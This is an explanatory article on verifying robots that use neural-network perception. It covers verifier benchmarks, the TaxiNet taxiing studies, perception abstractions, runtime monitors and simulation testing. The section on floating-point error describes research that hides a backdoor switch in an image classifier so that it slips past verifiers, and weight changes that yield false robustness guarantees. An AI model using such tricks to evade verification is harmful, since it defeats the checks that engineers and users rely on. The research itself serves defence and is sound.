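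| Networks | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | Rules about turning advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Drone controller, 275 parameters | Stability, with a small network standing in for the drone's motion | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifiers, up to 7.4 million | Same class after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100), up to 3.8 million | Same class after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
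| VGG-16 photo classifier, 138 million | Same class after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, up to 1.8 million | Same class after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Other problems ask whether a network's output always rises with a given input, or whether its predictions respect the limits of a power grid.

The overall share of 94% is a poor guide to how often a proof would succeed on a new network. Almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, on the other hand, leaves out images that simple bounding could already handle, which lowers the share. The traffic-sign result comes from only nine photographs, each tried with five sizes of ε, though it looks alarming because one of these networks classifies 96%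 of German test images correctly.

Another benchmark gives a fairer picture because its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The networks had been trained in a way that makes robustness easier to prove. One was trained to withstand changes of up to two steps per pixel value on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and 66.0% were both classified correctly and proved robust. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to eight steps, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A robot's designers would have to weigh this loss of accuracy against the guarantee.

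Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In the competition, a tool that reports a counterexample has to supply it, but a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool refutes it. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and α,β-CROWN for 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score deserves some doubt. Ladner and colleagues suggest a long-term goal of requiring tools to produce their proofs, which would let a separate program check them.

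### The network in the proof and the network that runs

A correct proof may concern a slightly different network from the one on the robot, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. The common 32-bit format, single precision, cannot store 16,777,217, so computing 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0. Subtracting first gives 1, and so does the 64-bit format in either order. A network's output can thus depend on the number format and on the order in which the hardware adds.

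*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that an attacker could use such errors to hide a network's lack of robustness from a verifier. Szász and colleagues built on this by hiding a switch in a network that recognises handwritten digits. A single added unit computes a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the number format or the order of addition. If the result matches the attacker's target, the network changes its answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another failed when a GPU running the PyTorch library processed images one at a time, but worked normally when the same GPU processed ten together.

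The team then ran ten verifier set-ups on the first 100 test images. All ten missed the switch that depends on number format and the hardest of three switches that depend on the order of addition, but all caught the easiest of the three. The hardest switch never triggered in the eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size that the team tried, although it would under some possible orders. A proof about exact arithmetic cannot rule out such a switch. According to Szász and colleagues, interval bounds cover the running network if its order of operations is fixed and the verifier exactly matches that order, precision and rounding.

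These networks were malicious by design, which leaves open how much rounding matters in an honestly trained one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined this for a fast kind of robustness check. The check uses the margin, the winning class's score minus a rival's, and a number L that limits how quickly the margin can change as the image changes. If the margin is 5 and L is 10, a change of size 0.3 can reduce the margin by at most 3, so the class stays the same. The general condition is:

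margin > L·ε

Here ε limits the overall distance between the two images, not the change in each pixel value.

Other researchers had formally proved the correctness of a certifier that applies this condition in exact arithmetic. Murray searched for false guarantees from that certifier. For three ordinarily trained networks, false guarantees existed only for changes of about 0.000002 or less. The search found none among the test images at the sizes that matter in practice, 0.141 to 0.3.

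The result changed when Murray altered the weights. In the digit network, the alteration added a million to each value in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect of that addition in the output layer. In exact arithmetic these steps almost cancel. In single precision, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding turns both 0.30 and 0.32 into 0.3125. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. A similar alteration to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false guarantees, or 7.9% of those issued.

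Murray fixes this by requiring the margin to exceed L·ε plus a proven limit on the rounding error. The new certifier rejected every guarantee that the search had refuted and needed only milliseconds per image. It also lost few valid guarantees, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of them. But it handles only networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, while most vision networks use convolutional layers. Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is separate and unverified.

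For a robot whose builders trained their own network, rounding is therefore probably a small problem at single precision. The problem grows with coarser formats. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false guarantees for changes of up to about 0.009, thousands of times larger than in single precision. A network from an untrusted supplier is a more serious concern, because the supplier may have chosen its weights to exploit rounding. Another solution is to use integer or fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors are easier to bound.

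### The missing specification for perception

Even a sound proof about the network that actually runs would not solve the robot's main problem, which is defining the inputs the proof must cover. In ACAS Xu, the inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write down the set "another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching" as a few inequalities. The inputs to a vision network are pixel values, and nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, because a program that could decide exactly which images belong to it would be a perfect pedestrian detector. Pedestrians may be tall or short, half hidden by a van, or dark against a dark wall.

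Researchers therefore prove a different property from the one a robot needs:

- Proved: for every image within ε of this photograph, the network gives the same class.
- Needed: for every image that contains a pedestrian, the network reports a pedestrian.

A network that gives the same answer for every image, whether "pedestrian" or "clear", is perfectly robust. If a network misses the pedestrian in a photograph, proving robustness around that photograph shows only that it will still miss the pedestrian after small pixel changes. Checking that the network classifies the original photograph correctly solves this problem for that photograph, but people can label only a finite number of photographs. The guarantee does not cover photographs that differ from the labelled ones by more than ε, and the network may be less accurate on those. For instance, one of the competition's traffic-sign networks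 scored 96% on German signs, 88% on Belgian signs and 82% on Chinese signs.

A larger ε cannot close the gap either. If every pixel value could move by half its full range, each photograph's set would include the same uniform grey image. No network could then be robust around both a street with a pedestrian and an empty street, because it would have to give the grey image two classes. Luckcuck says the key correctness question for a deep network is whether it could give different classes to two inputs that look identical to a person. A small ε is a reasonable mathematical substitute for "look identical", but it does not cover a pedestrian who takes one step to the left. The new image looks different and many of its pixels change by large amounts, yet the network must still report a pedestrian.

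Some researchers define D by physical changes instead of pixel changes. For the indoor classifiers in the table, the benchmark uses a dense three-dimensional scan of rooms to calculate how each pixel changes as the camera moves or turns. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a 4,000th of a degree. A robot travelling at one metre per second moves a hundredth of a millimetre in ten microseconds.

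Another approach places a second network, trained to draw images, in front of the one to be verified. In one competition benchmark, the drawing network takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then has only five inputs, and it checks that the distance estimated by the network being verified stays close to the requested one. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the benchmark's 21 problems and refuted 12. Such a proof covers the pictures that the drawing network can produce, which may not include everything a real camera will record.

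In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) describe stating the properties of vision systems as simple conditions on a network's inputs and outputs as an open challenge. They can avoid this problem for an aircraft that lands by camera because a runway has simple geometry. Their model treats the runway's two edges as straight lines and the camera as an ideal pinhole that makes each pixel black or white. The image then depends only on the aircraft's three position coordinates and its pitch angle.

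Santa Cruz and Shoukry turn this camera model into a ReLU network with hand-chosen weights and connect it to the network that steers the aircraft, so that they can use an ordinary network verifier. A camera's projection involves dividing by distance, which a ReLU network cannot represent exactly, so they describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway's edges appear in the image. The verifier can then check whether every position in a given region leads to an acceptable steering command, which allows proofs that include the aircraft's motion. The model has no fog, glare, worn paint or other aircraft on the runway, and the proof may not cover real images affected by any of these.

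## Proofs about learned perception and symbolic decisions together

Unlike a runway, most places where robots work are too complex to describe by geometry. To include vision in a proof about a robot, researchers usually replace the camera and neural network in the model with a much smaller component called a perception abstraction. It takes the robot's true situation as input and outputs what the network might report, often with a probability for each possible report. A model checker can then examine the whole closed loop, because the model no longer contains pixels or network parameters.

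For the warehouse robot, the abstraction could be a single rule: if there is an obstacle, the network reports it with probability 0.98 and misses it with probability 0.02. These probabilities replace the missing premise that the robot believes in every real obstacle. Combined with the proof about the planner, they give a probability that the robot advances towards an obstacle. How far that result can be trusted depends on where the probabilities come from and how the model uses them.

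### The TaxiNet study

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a neural network with 24 layers, receives a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses the two estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

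Boeing wanted two safety properties. The aircraft must always stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because any farther would take it off the taxiway. It must also never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because a larger angle would make it hard to manoeuvre.

To make the model finite, the team divided the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 metres wide, and the headings into three ranges: left, straight and right. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and heading, and counted how often each true state led to each reported state. Such a table of counts is a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

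| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 2,101 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

TaxiNet identified the correct heading range in 70.0% of the images and the correct strip in 62.4%. It recognised a left heading almost every time but a right heading about half the time. The team thinks the camera's position may explain the difference.

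Each row of the matrix becomes one line of the perception abstraction. For example, when the aircraft points right, the abstraction outputs "straight" with probability 0.377, "left" with 0.107 and "right" with 0.516. The team treated heading errors and position errors as independent to keep the model small.

They then added a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion. In each step the controller commands a left turn, a right turn or no turn. An aircraft that points right and receives the command "go straight" moves one strip to the right. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic models, can compute the answer to a question such as:

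P(◇ off the taxiway) = ?

This is the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a chosen number of steps. PRISM computed it for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

The study presents its results as charts, but it also includes the code of the model. For an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead, the code gives these probabilities of failure within nine steps:

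| Failure | TaxiNet alone | TaxiNet with a runtime guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Turns more than 35 degrees | 8.6% | 4.0% |

With perfect perception, the aircraft in this model would keep going straight, so every failure comes from a perception error. The percentages are weak evidence about the risk of the real Boeing system, because the model's aircraft moves sideways by a whole strip at a time and the model doesn't include its speed. They are more useful for comparing two versions of the same system, such as TaxiNet with and without the guard.

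The guard checks each image before the controller uses TaxiNet's estimate. To build it, the team ran TaxiNet on a separate set of 5,554 images and searched for combinations of values inside the network that occurred only when an estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One of the resulting rules matched 755 images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them. If a new image matches one of the chosen rules, the system discards it and takes another. After ten discarded images in a row, it aborts.

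Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard. Keeping only these images raised the share of correct headings from 70.0% to 76.0% and the share of correct positions from 62.4% to 65.8%. In the model, this modest gain in accuracy prevents about two fifths of the departures from the taxiway and more than half of the excessive turns. However, about a quarter of the headings and a third of the positions estimated from the images that passed were still wrong.

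### Confidence intervals

The probabilities in the abstraction are estimates from a limited number of images. With 744 errors in 1,972 images, the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 36% to 40%. The team used the tool FACT to carry this uncertainty through to the result. FACT treats each error rate as an unknown, derives a formula for the probability of failure, and finds the lowest and highest failure probabilities compatible with the counts at a chosen confidence level. This study used levels from 95% to 99%.

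The formula grows quickly with the number of steps. The team could not get results for more than three aircraft movements within a two-hour limit.

They also had to leave out errors that never occurred in the images. For instance, TaxiNet never output "right" for an aircraft pointing left, but the absence of this error in 2,101 images does not make it impossible. An error with a true rate of 0.14% would be absent from that many images about one time in twenty. For the far-left strip, which has only 398 images, the equivalent rate is 0.75%. In one small case the team managed to include the unobserved errors, and the intervals hardly changed.

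More images would narrow the intervals but would not correct for a difference between the test images and the aircraft's operating conditions, because the intervals measure only the effect of a limited sample.

### Errors that persist

A Markov chain treats the error in each image as a fresh draw. Suppose that the aircraft points right and TaxiNet reports "straight", which happened in 37.7% of such images. If errors are independent, the probability of three such errors in a row is:

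0.377 × 0.377 × 0.377 = 0.054

But the camera takes the next image a moment later, from almost the same place and in the same light. If glare from a low sun caused the first error, it will probably cause the next two as well. In the extreme case, where one cause makes all three reports wrong, the probability of three errors in a row is 0.377, seven times as high as if the errors were independent. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases because it counts each image separately.

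The effect on the safety property is larger. Suppose that the aircraft is on the centre line and points right. In the model, three "go straight" commands in a row then take it across the two strips on the right and off the taxiway. One way to produce these commands is for TaxiNet to report "centre, straight" three times:

| Step | True strip | Probability of reporting "centre" | Probability of reporting "straight" | Both, if independent |
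|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Centre | 0.842 | 0.377 | 0.317 |
| 2 | Right | 0.339 | 0.377 | 0.128 |
| 3 | Far right | 0.240 | 0.377 | 0.090 |

Multiplying the error rates in the last column gives a probability of about 0.004 for this route off the taxiway. If a single cause produces all the wrong reports, the same measured rates allow a probability as high as 0.24, the smallest of the individual rates.

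PRISM's answer is exact for the Markov chain, but the aircraft's actual failure probability could be higher or lower. Some failures in the model need only one error, such as a right turn when the aircraft already points right. Persistent errors can make these failures less common because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. With two chances of error of 10% each, at least one error occurs in 19% of runs if the errors are independent, but in only 10% if they always occur together. To find out whether persistence raises or lowers the failure probability, engineers would need images recorded in sequence during real taxiing, since a larger collection of separate images would not show this.

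The guard's checks can also fail persistently. Ten failures in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million if they are independent, but in fog every image might fail. If the aircraft can stop safely, this error is less dangerous because it only leads to an abort.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their figures assume the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see in operation, and that operating conditions do not change over time. They describe relaxing these assumptions as a challenge for future research. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) makes the more general criticism that an abstraction fitted to data may leave out errors the real system makes. The abstraction then fails the condition for transferring a proof, and the checker may declare an unsafe system safe.

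### One abstraction for each condition

One answer is to include persistent causes of error, such as poor lighting, in the model. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and built a separate abstraction for each group. TaxiNet's heading output was correct for 91.25% of the bright images but 53.87% of the dark ones. For dark images in which the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, it output "centred, pointing left" 621 times and the correct state 499 times.

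The team then modelled taxiing as a sequence of scenarios, each lasting 20 steps in one lighting condition. For comparison, they added a "pooled" condition, drawing the lighting afresh at every step in the proportions of the original collection. The table gives the highest probability of failure over two scenarios when the aircraft is at least 90% likely to start centred and straight, and when it is at least 90% likely to start on the far right.

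| Lighting | Starts centred and straight | Starts on the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |

From a centred start, the pooled figure is ten times the risk in constant bright light and just over half the risk in constant darkness. An operator who relied on the pooled figure would have no reason to restrict the system to daylight, which would be the most effective precaution in the table.

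Calculating the risk over a long sequence of scenarios takes little computation with this method. The team analyzes each scenario once, computing the probability of failure and of each possible end state for every starting state. The risk over two scenarios is the probability of failing in the first, plus the probability of surviving the first and then failing in the second, given the state in which the aircraft ended the first. Preparing both TaxiNet scenarios took about 80 seconds, after which a computer could combine them in any order almost instantly.

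Nobody knows in advance in what order bright and dark stretches will come, so the team also proved a rule for unknown orders. Suppose that a condition on the aircraft's starting state limits the risk of every scenario to ε, and that the condition still holds after any scenario the aircraft survives. Then the risk over k scenarios, in any order, is at most:

1 − (1 − ε)^k

For any mixture of bright and dark, the team found a suitable condition with ε = 0.306. The limit is then 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five. These limits are correct but of no practical use. For bright light alone, the team could use ε = 0.01, which gives a limit of 9.6% for ten scenarios.

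Watson and colleagues repeated the analysis for a simulated model of a small racing car that senses the track with a laser scanner. From a good start, the highest risk of failure was 6.9% over four right-hand bends but 33.8% over four left-hand bends. The risk was zero over any number of straight segments. However, in this kind of abstraction, an error that never occurs in the test data has probability zero, so a zero risk depends on how thorough the data are. The car's controller was also always given the correct segment type.

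Splitting the data removes only the causes that somebody has thought of. Within each lighting condition, the model still treats errors as independent, so glare that lasts several seconds on a bright afternoon has the same effect as before. An expert has to list the conditions and collect images for each one. The method also assumes that conditions change abruptly between scenarios. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes, such as dusk, to future work. They also warn against taking their high failure probabilities too literally, because their vehicle models are so simple.

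### Finding out which errors matter

Another approach needs no probabilities. Instead of measuring how often the network is wrong, it calculates which wrong reports the rest of the system can tolerate. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, a way to verify a large system in parts, which *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed for systems with neural networks. Its simplest rule has two premises:

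1. If perception satisfies the assumption A, the aircraft satisfies the safety property.
2. Perception satisfies A.

Together they imply that the aircraft satisfies the safety property. The warehouse robot's missing premise is one example of A, but such an assumption may be stronger than the robot needs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) showed how to compute the weakest A, which rules out only the reports that could lead to a failure.

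Their program starts with a model of the controller and the aircraft in which the network may report anything. It marks the failure states and works backwards, marking every state from which perception can no longer prevent a failure. It then forbids each report that would lead into a marked state. The team applied this to a version of the taxiing system with three strips and three heading ranges, which gives nine possible reports.

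Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand strip and points right. The program allows three of the nine reports: the correct one, "right strip, pointing right", and two wrong ones, "right strip, straight" and "centre, pointing right". All three make the controller turn left. But if TaxiNet gets both the position and the heading wrong and reports "centre, straight", the aircraft leaves the taxiway. An ordinary accuracy score counts this error as no worse than the two allowed ones, although only this one is dangerous.

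The first premise is then true by construction, however often errors occur and however long they persist. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of the second premise infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can describe the camera and its surroundings precisely enough. They suggest using the computed conditions to train and test the network, and Boeing is already using these conditions to help work out requirements for the network. A test on labelled images can show that the network breaks a condition, but it cannot prove that the network never will.

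The team also turned the assumption into a monitor that checks the network's reports while the aircraft moves. The monitor can detect dangerous reports without being given the aircraft's true position. The modelled aircraft starts from a known position and responds to every command in exactly one way, so the reports so far determine its current position. Wind or a slipping tyre would make a real aircraft drift away from this calculated position.

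The monitor for three strips has only seven states. For 101 strips it has 301, and computing it took 82 seconds. PRISM confirmed that the model with the monitor satisfies both safety properties. However, for both versions of TaxiNet that the team tried, the probability that the monitor intervenes and stops the modelled aircraft approaches 1 as the journey gets longer.

### Putting the camera back into the proof

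Some researchers keep the real network in the proof and replace only the camera. The verifier then needs a mathematical description of the real images that the network may receive. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established method provides this description. There are two substitutes for it.

One approach uses exact geometry, as in the runway model by Santa Cruz and Shoukry. Their camera model switches a pixel on if a runway edge crosses one of the pixel's four sides. The crossing test compares the signs of a few quantities. ReLU units can do this by computing absolute values, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). This takes 68 units per pixel for each runway edge, or 17,408 units per edge for a 16-by-16-pixel image.

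Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the possible views of the runway into 4,096 regions and used a network verifier to check that the steering command varies little enough within each region. The network passed, and the check took an average of 76 seconds per region, a rate at which all 4,096 would take about 3.6 days. The search through the aircraft's movements covered two seconds of flight, or 50 metres, in steps of a tenth of a second. It checked that the aircraft avoids one particular unsafe combination of height, distance and pitch. They say their method cannot yet include noise in the image and that larger images make it slower.

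The other substitute is a generative network, which draws images, like the one in the competition's vehicle benchmark. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained one to draw what a camera on an aircraft's wing would see during taxiing. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as where the dashes of the centre line appear. The team fed its images into the network that estimates position and heading. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is few enough for a thorough proof.

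The proof divides all combinations of position and heading into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle that any drawn image could cause. It uses these angles to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeats this step until the set of reachable cells stops changing. The proof shows that an aircraft starting anywhere across the width of the runway, and pointing within 10 degrees of straight, comes close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

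This guarantee does not assume that errors are independent. At every step, the calculation allows for the worst image that the generative network can produce, so the guarantee holds even if a misleading image persists for any number of steps. But it covers only images that the network can produce, and the network was trained on 10,000 images of a single 200-metre stretch of runway, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. These images came from a flight simulator, X-Plane 11, not a real camera. The team left other weather and times of day to future work.

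Katz and colleagues measured how well the drawn images cover the training images by calculating the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the network can draw. This helped them choose between two generative networks, one of which could draw the runway only between the dashes of its centre line. Even when the distance is small, the controller might respond differently to the real image than to the nearest drawn image. A proof of local robustness around every drawn image would close part of this gap, and the team names combining such proofs with the generative network as a next step. The measure also doesn't cover images unlike those in the training set.

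Santa Cruz and Shoukry object to learned abstractions for this reason: researchers have tested them only on samples, without any formal guarantee that they represent the camera. The objection is fair, but exact geometry has a similar weakness, since only tests can show whether real images fit its equations. The three kinds of model leave different questions open:

| What replaces the camera | Result | What remains unproved about real images |
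|---|---|---|
| Measured error rates, with the network also replaced | A probability of failure | Errors are as frequent as in the test images, and independent from one image to the next |
| Exact geometry | A guarantee for every modelled view | Real images contain nothing but two clean runway edges |
| A generative network | A guarantee for every image it can draw | It can draw every image that the camera will record |

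### Scene graphs as a proposed interface

TaxiNet passes only a position and a heading to its controller. The controller of a car in a city needs much more, including where people are and which way they are moving. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks in such robots should pass on structured descriptions such as scene graphs. The article, which Păsăreanu co-wrote, sets out a research agenda based on discussions at a programme of the AAAI'26 conference.

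A scene graph lists objects and the relations between them, for example "pedestrian on crossing" and "van in front of pedestrian". Zheng and colleagues argue that verification lacks descriptions at this level. A goal such as "do not harm humans" is too vague to formalise, while a single pixel means too little for a rule to use. With a scene graph, the planner's rules and the safety properties could use the same relations. An assumption about the network could then be "every pedestrian on the crossing appears in the graph within 0.2 seconds". They also call for graphs that record how uncertain each entry is, for assume-guarantee reasoning between the parts of the robot, and for using the same descriptions in tests and monitoring.

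The article reports no experiments. An earlier proposal, *NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes a layered design for driverless cars with a scene graph at the top, and includes a preliminary result. The team trained a network to extract scene graphs from videos, using temporal-logic descriptions of what happens in each video as the training signal. They say it did better than existing methods on three collections of videos, but the paper gives no figures. The result suggests that logical descriptions can help train such a network. It doesn't show that the graphs are accurate enough for a safety proof, and the team did not verify a robot with them. Proving properties of the scene graphs, adapting them during operation and installing the system in vehicles are still plans.

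So far, researchers have demonstrated these proofs only for small interfaces, such as the 15 combinations of position and heading in the TaxiNet model. A scene graph with only ten yes-or-no relations has 1,024 possible versions, so its confusion matrix has more than a million entries. With 400 images for each version, about as many as TaxiNet had for its rarest strip, engineers would need over 400,000 labelled images for a single lighting condition. They could avoid most of this work by measuring each relation separately, but they would then have to assume that errors in different relations are independent. That assumption can fail, because a van that hides a pedestrian can remove several relations from the graph at once.

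## Tests in simulation and what simulators leave out

Simulated tests include physical details, such as the shape of every shelf, the mass of the robot and an image for each camera position, but they do not search exhaustively.

A simulated test repeats a short cycle. The simulator computes what the sensors would record and passes this to the robot's own software, which returns commands for the motors. The simulator then calculates the forces on the robot and advances its motion by a few milliseconds. A separate program, the test oracle, decides whether the run satisfied the property being tested.

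Tests in simulation are cheap, and nobody gets hurt. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022) cites an estimate that driverless cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles on real roads, and perhaps hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Current simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026). But the results are useful only if the simulated robot behaves enough like the real one.

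### The parts of the reality gap

Aljalbout and colleagues describe the reality gap as many smaller gaps with different causes. Six kinds are directly relevant to the properties that verifiers prove, and the warehouse robot could encounter most of them.

**Contact and friction.** When a gripper closes on a crate, the materials deform, friction changes with sliding speed, and the surfaces may alternate between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, simulators usually model the contact at a few points with a simplified friction law. A real crate may therefore slide out of a grip that held in simulation, which would violate the property "once the robot has lifted a crate, it holds it until the packing station".

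**Motors and batteries.** Most simulated motors deliver the commanded turning force immediately. Real motors respond with a lag, their gears have some play, and the manufacturer's built-in software may filter or limit the commands. Battery voltage also falls under heavy load and with age, which weakens the motors. A robot with an old battery could accelerate too slowly to meet the requirement "after entering the forklift crossing, the robot leaves it within four seconds".

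**Sensors and images.** Many simulated cameras are ideal pinholes without lens flare. Simulated noise often has a fixed strength and an independent random error for each reading, whereas real noise depends on temperature, light and surfaces, and can persist from one reading to the next. In simulation, a good image soon follows a bad one, so the robot may always form the belief "obstacle" within 0.2 seconds. On the real robot, several bad images in a row would delay the belief past that limit.

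Real networks delay some messages between computers and lose others, while simulated messages arrive almost perfectly. Many robots slow to a stop when they receive no messages for a long time, and simulators almost never include this reaction. Lost messages could break the timing property from the platoon study, that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

**Software timing.** The robot's programs may run at a different rate in simulation. A planner might make 20 decisions per second on a developer's workstation but only five on the robot's busy computer. At 2 metres per second, the robot would then travel 40 centimetres between decisions instead of 10. The hybrid proof that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle assumes a maximum time between decisions, so it doesn't apply if the robot takes longer.

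Simulated people usually follow fixed paths and react to the robot in a few simple ways, such as stepping aside. A planner that relies on this behavior may satisfy the liveness property ◇ delivered (the delivery eventually happens) in every simulated run, yet fail to deliver in a real building when two workers stand talking in a narrow aisle.

Some of these differences grow over time. Parts wear, and heat affects motors, sensors and batteries, so a simulator that matched the new robot may not match it a year later.

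### A stopping test that passes only in simulation

Small errors in two of these parts are enough to reverse a test result. Suppose the warehouse robot is travelling at 2 metres per second when its sensors detect a crate 1.5 metres ahead. The simulated robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared and reacts in 0.1 seconds. On the real floor, dust reduces the braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, and the camera, network and messages together take 0.25 seconds. The stopping distance is v²/(2b) + v·t, as in the hybrid proof:

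| Braking (m/s²) | Reaction time (s) | Distance needed (m) | Margin with 1.5 m available (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (simulator) | 0.10 (simulator) | 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.20 | +0.30 |
| 1.5 (floor) | 0.10 (simulator) | 1.33 + 0.20 = 1.53 | −0.03 |
| 2.0 (simulator) | 0.25 (floor) | 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50 | 0 |
| 1.5 (floor) | 0.25 (floor) | 1.33 + 0.50 = 1.83 | −0.33 |

The simulated robot stops 30 centimetres short of the crate, but the real one has only a metre left when its brakes take effect and hits the crate at 1 metre per second. Either error alone would use up the 30-centimetre margin.

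Repeating the simulation a thousand times would not reveal the problem, because every run would use the same two wrong values. A proof that used those values would also be wrong about the real robot. Engineers could instead test with the weakest braking and longest delay they expect on the floor, or slow the robot down. At 1.75 metres per second, it needs 1.46 metres to stop, even with the floor's braking and delay. Aljalbout and colleagues also recommend lower speeds, because a slow robot is less sensitive to modelling errors, delays and noise.

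### Searching for failures

Engineers rarely know in advance which conditions will cause a failure, so they use falsification, an automated search in simulation for a case that violates a property.

A search through simulated tests needs a parameter space, a list of the quantities that can vary and the range of each. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a logical scenario, which leaves these quantities open, from a concrete scenario, which fixes them all so that a simulator can run it. In the paper's overtaking example, one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another and finishes 5 to 10 metres ahead. The paper's program generates concrete versions of a scenario and checks that each simulated run matches the description.

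For the warehouse robot, the logical scenario might be a worker stepping out from behind a shelf. The parameters could be the worker's walking speed and distance from the robot, the robot's load, how slippery the floor is and how bright the lights are.

The search also needs a score, usually the robustness margin. For the property "always, the clearance is above zero", this is the smallest clearance during the run. Two runs with smallest clearances of 0.9 and 0.2 metres both pass, but the second is closer to failure, so the search should try more cases like it. A simple program might run 100 random cases, keep the ten with the lowest scores, choose 100 new cases near those ten, and repeat until a score falls below zero or time runs out.

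If the program finds a failure, engineers have a specific case to examine, but finding none does not prove the property true. Suppose the robot fails only when each of the five parameters lies in one particular tenth of its range. Those cases make up 1 in 100,000 of the parameter space, and 10,000 random runs would miss them all about 90% of the time. The score helps only if the clearance shrinks gradually as the search approaches the failure. If the neural network suddenly stops recognising people below a certain brightness, runs just above that brightness may look safe.

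After 2,000 independent random runs without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.15% of such runs would fail. They can't say this after a guided search, because the program did not choose its cases independently. Neither method accounts for parameters that nobody listed or errors in the simulator itself.

Even a single case may need many runs. *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* points out that a test can pass once and fail the next time with the same world and mission, because the timing of the robot's software and the simulator varies. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, a tester needs 29 runs of the same case to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

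### How many bugs a crude simulator can find

An inaccurate simulator can still find many programming errors. For example, Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study of 33 bugs in their survey. *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?* (Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues, 2017), the researchers' own presentation of that study, gives a weaker result than the survey does. The researchers took the 33 bugs from the history of changes to the robot's code, not from a record of field failures, and reproduced only 11 of them.

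The robot, Mana, drives over rough ground and chooses among arc-shaped paths using a method designed for Mars rovers. The simulator initially left out inertia, forces between the wheels and the ground, and slippery areas. The team read fewer than 400 code changes, selected those that fixed bugs, and tried to reproduce each bug by restoring the old software or putting the error into the current version.

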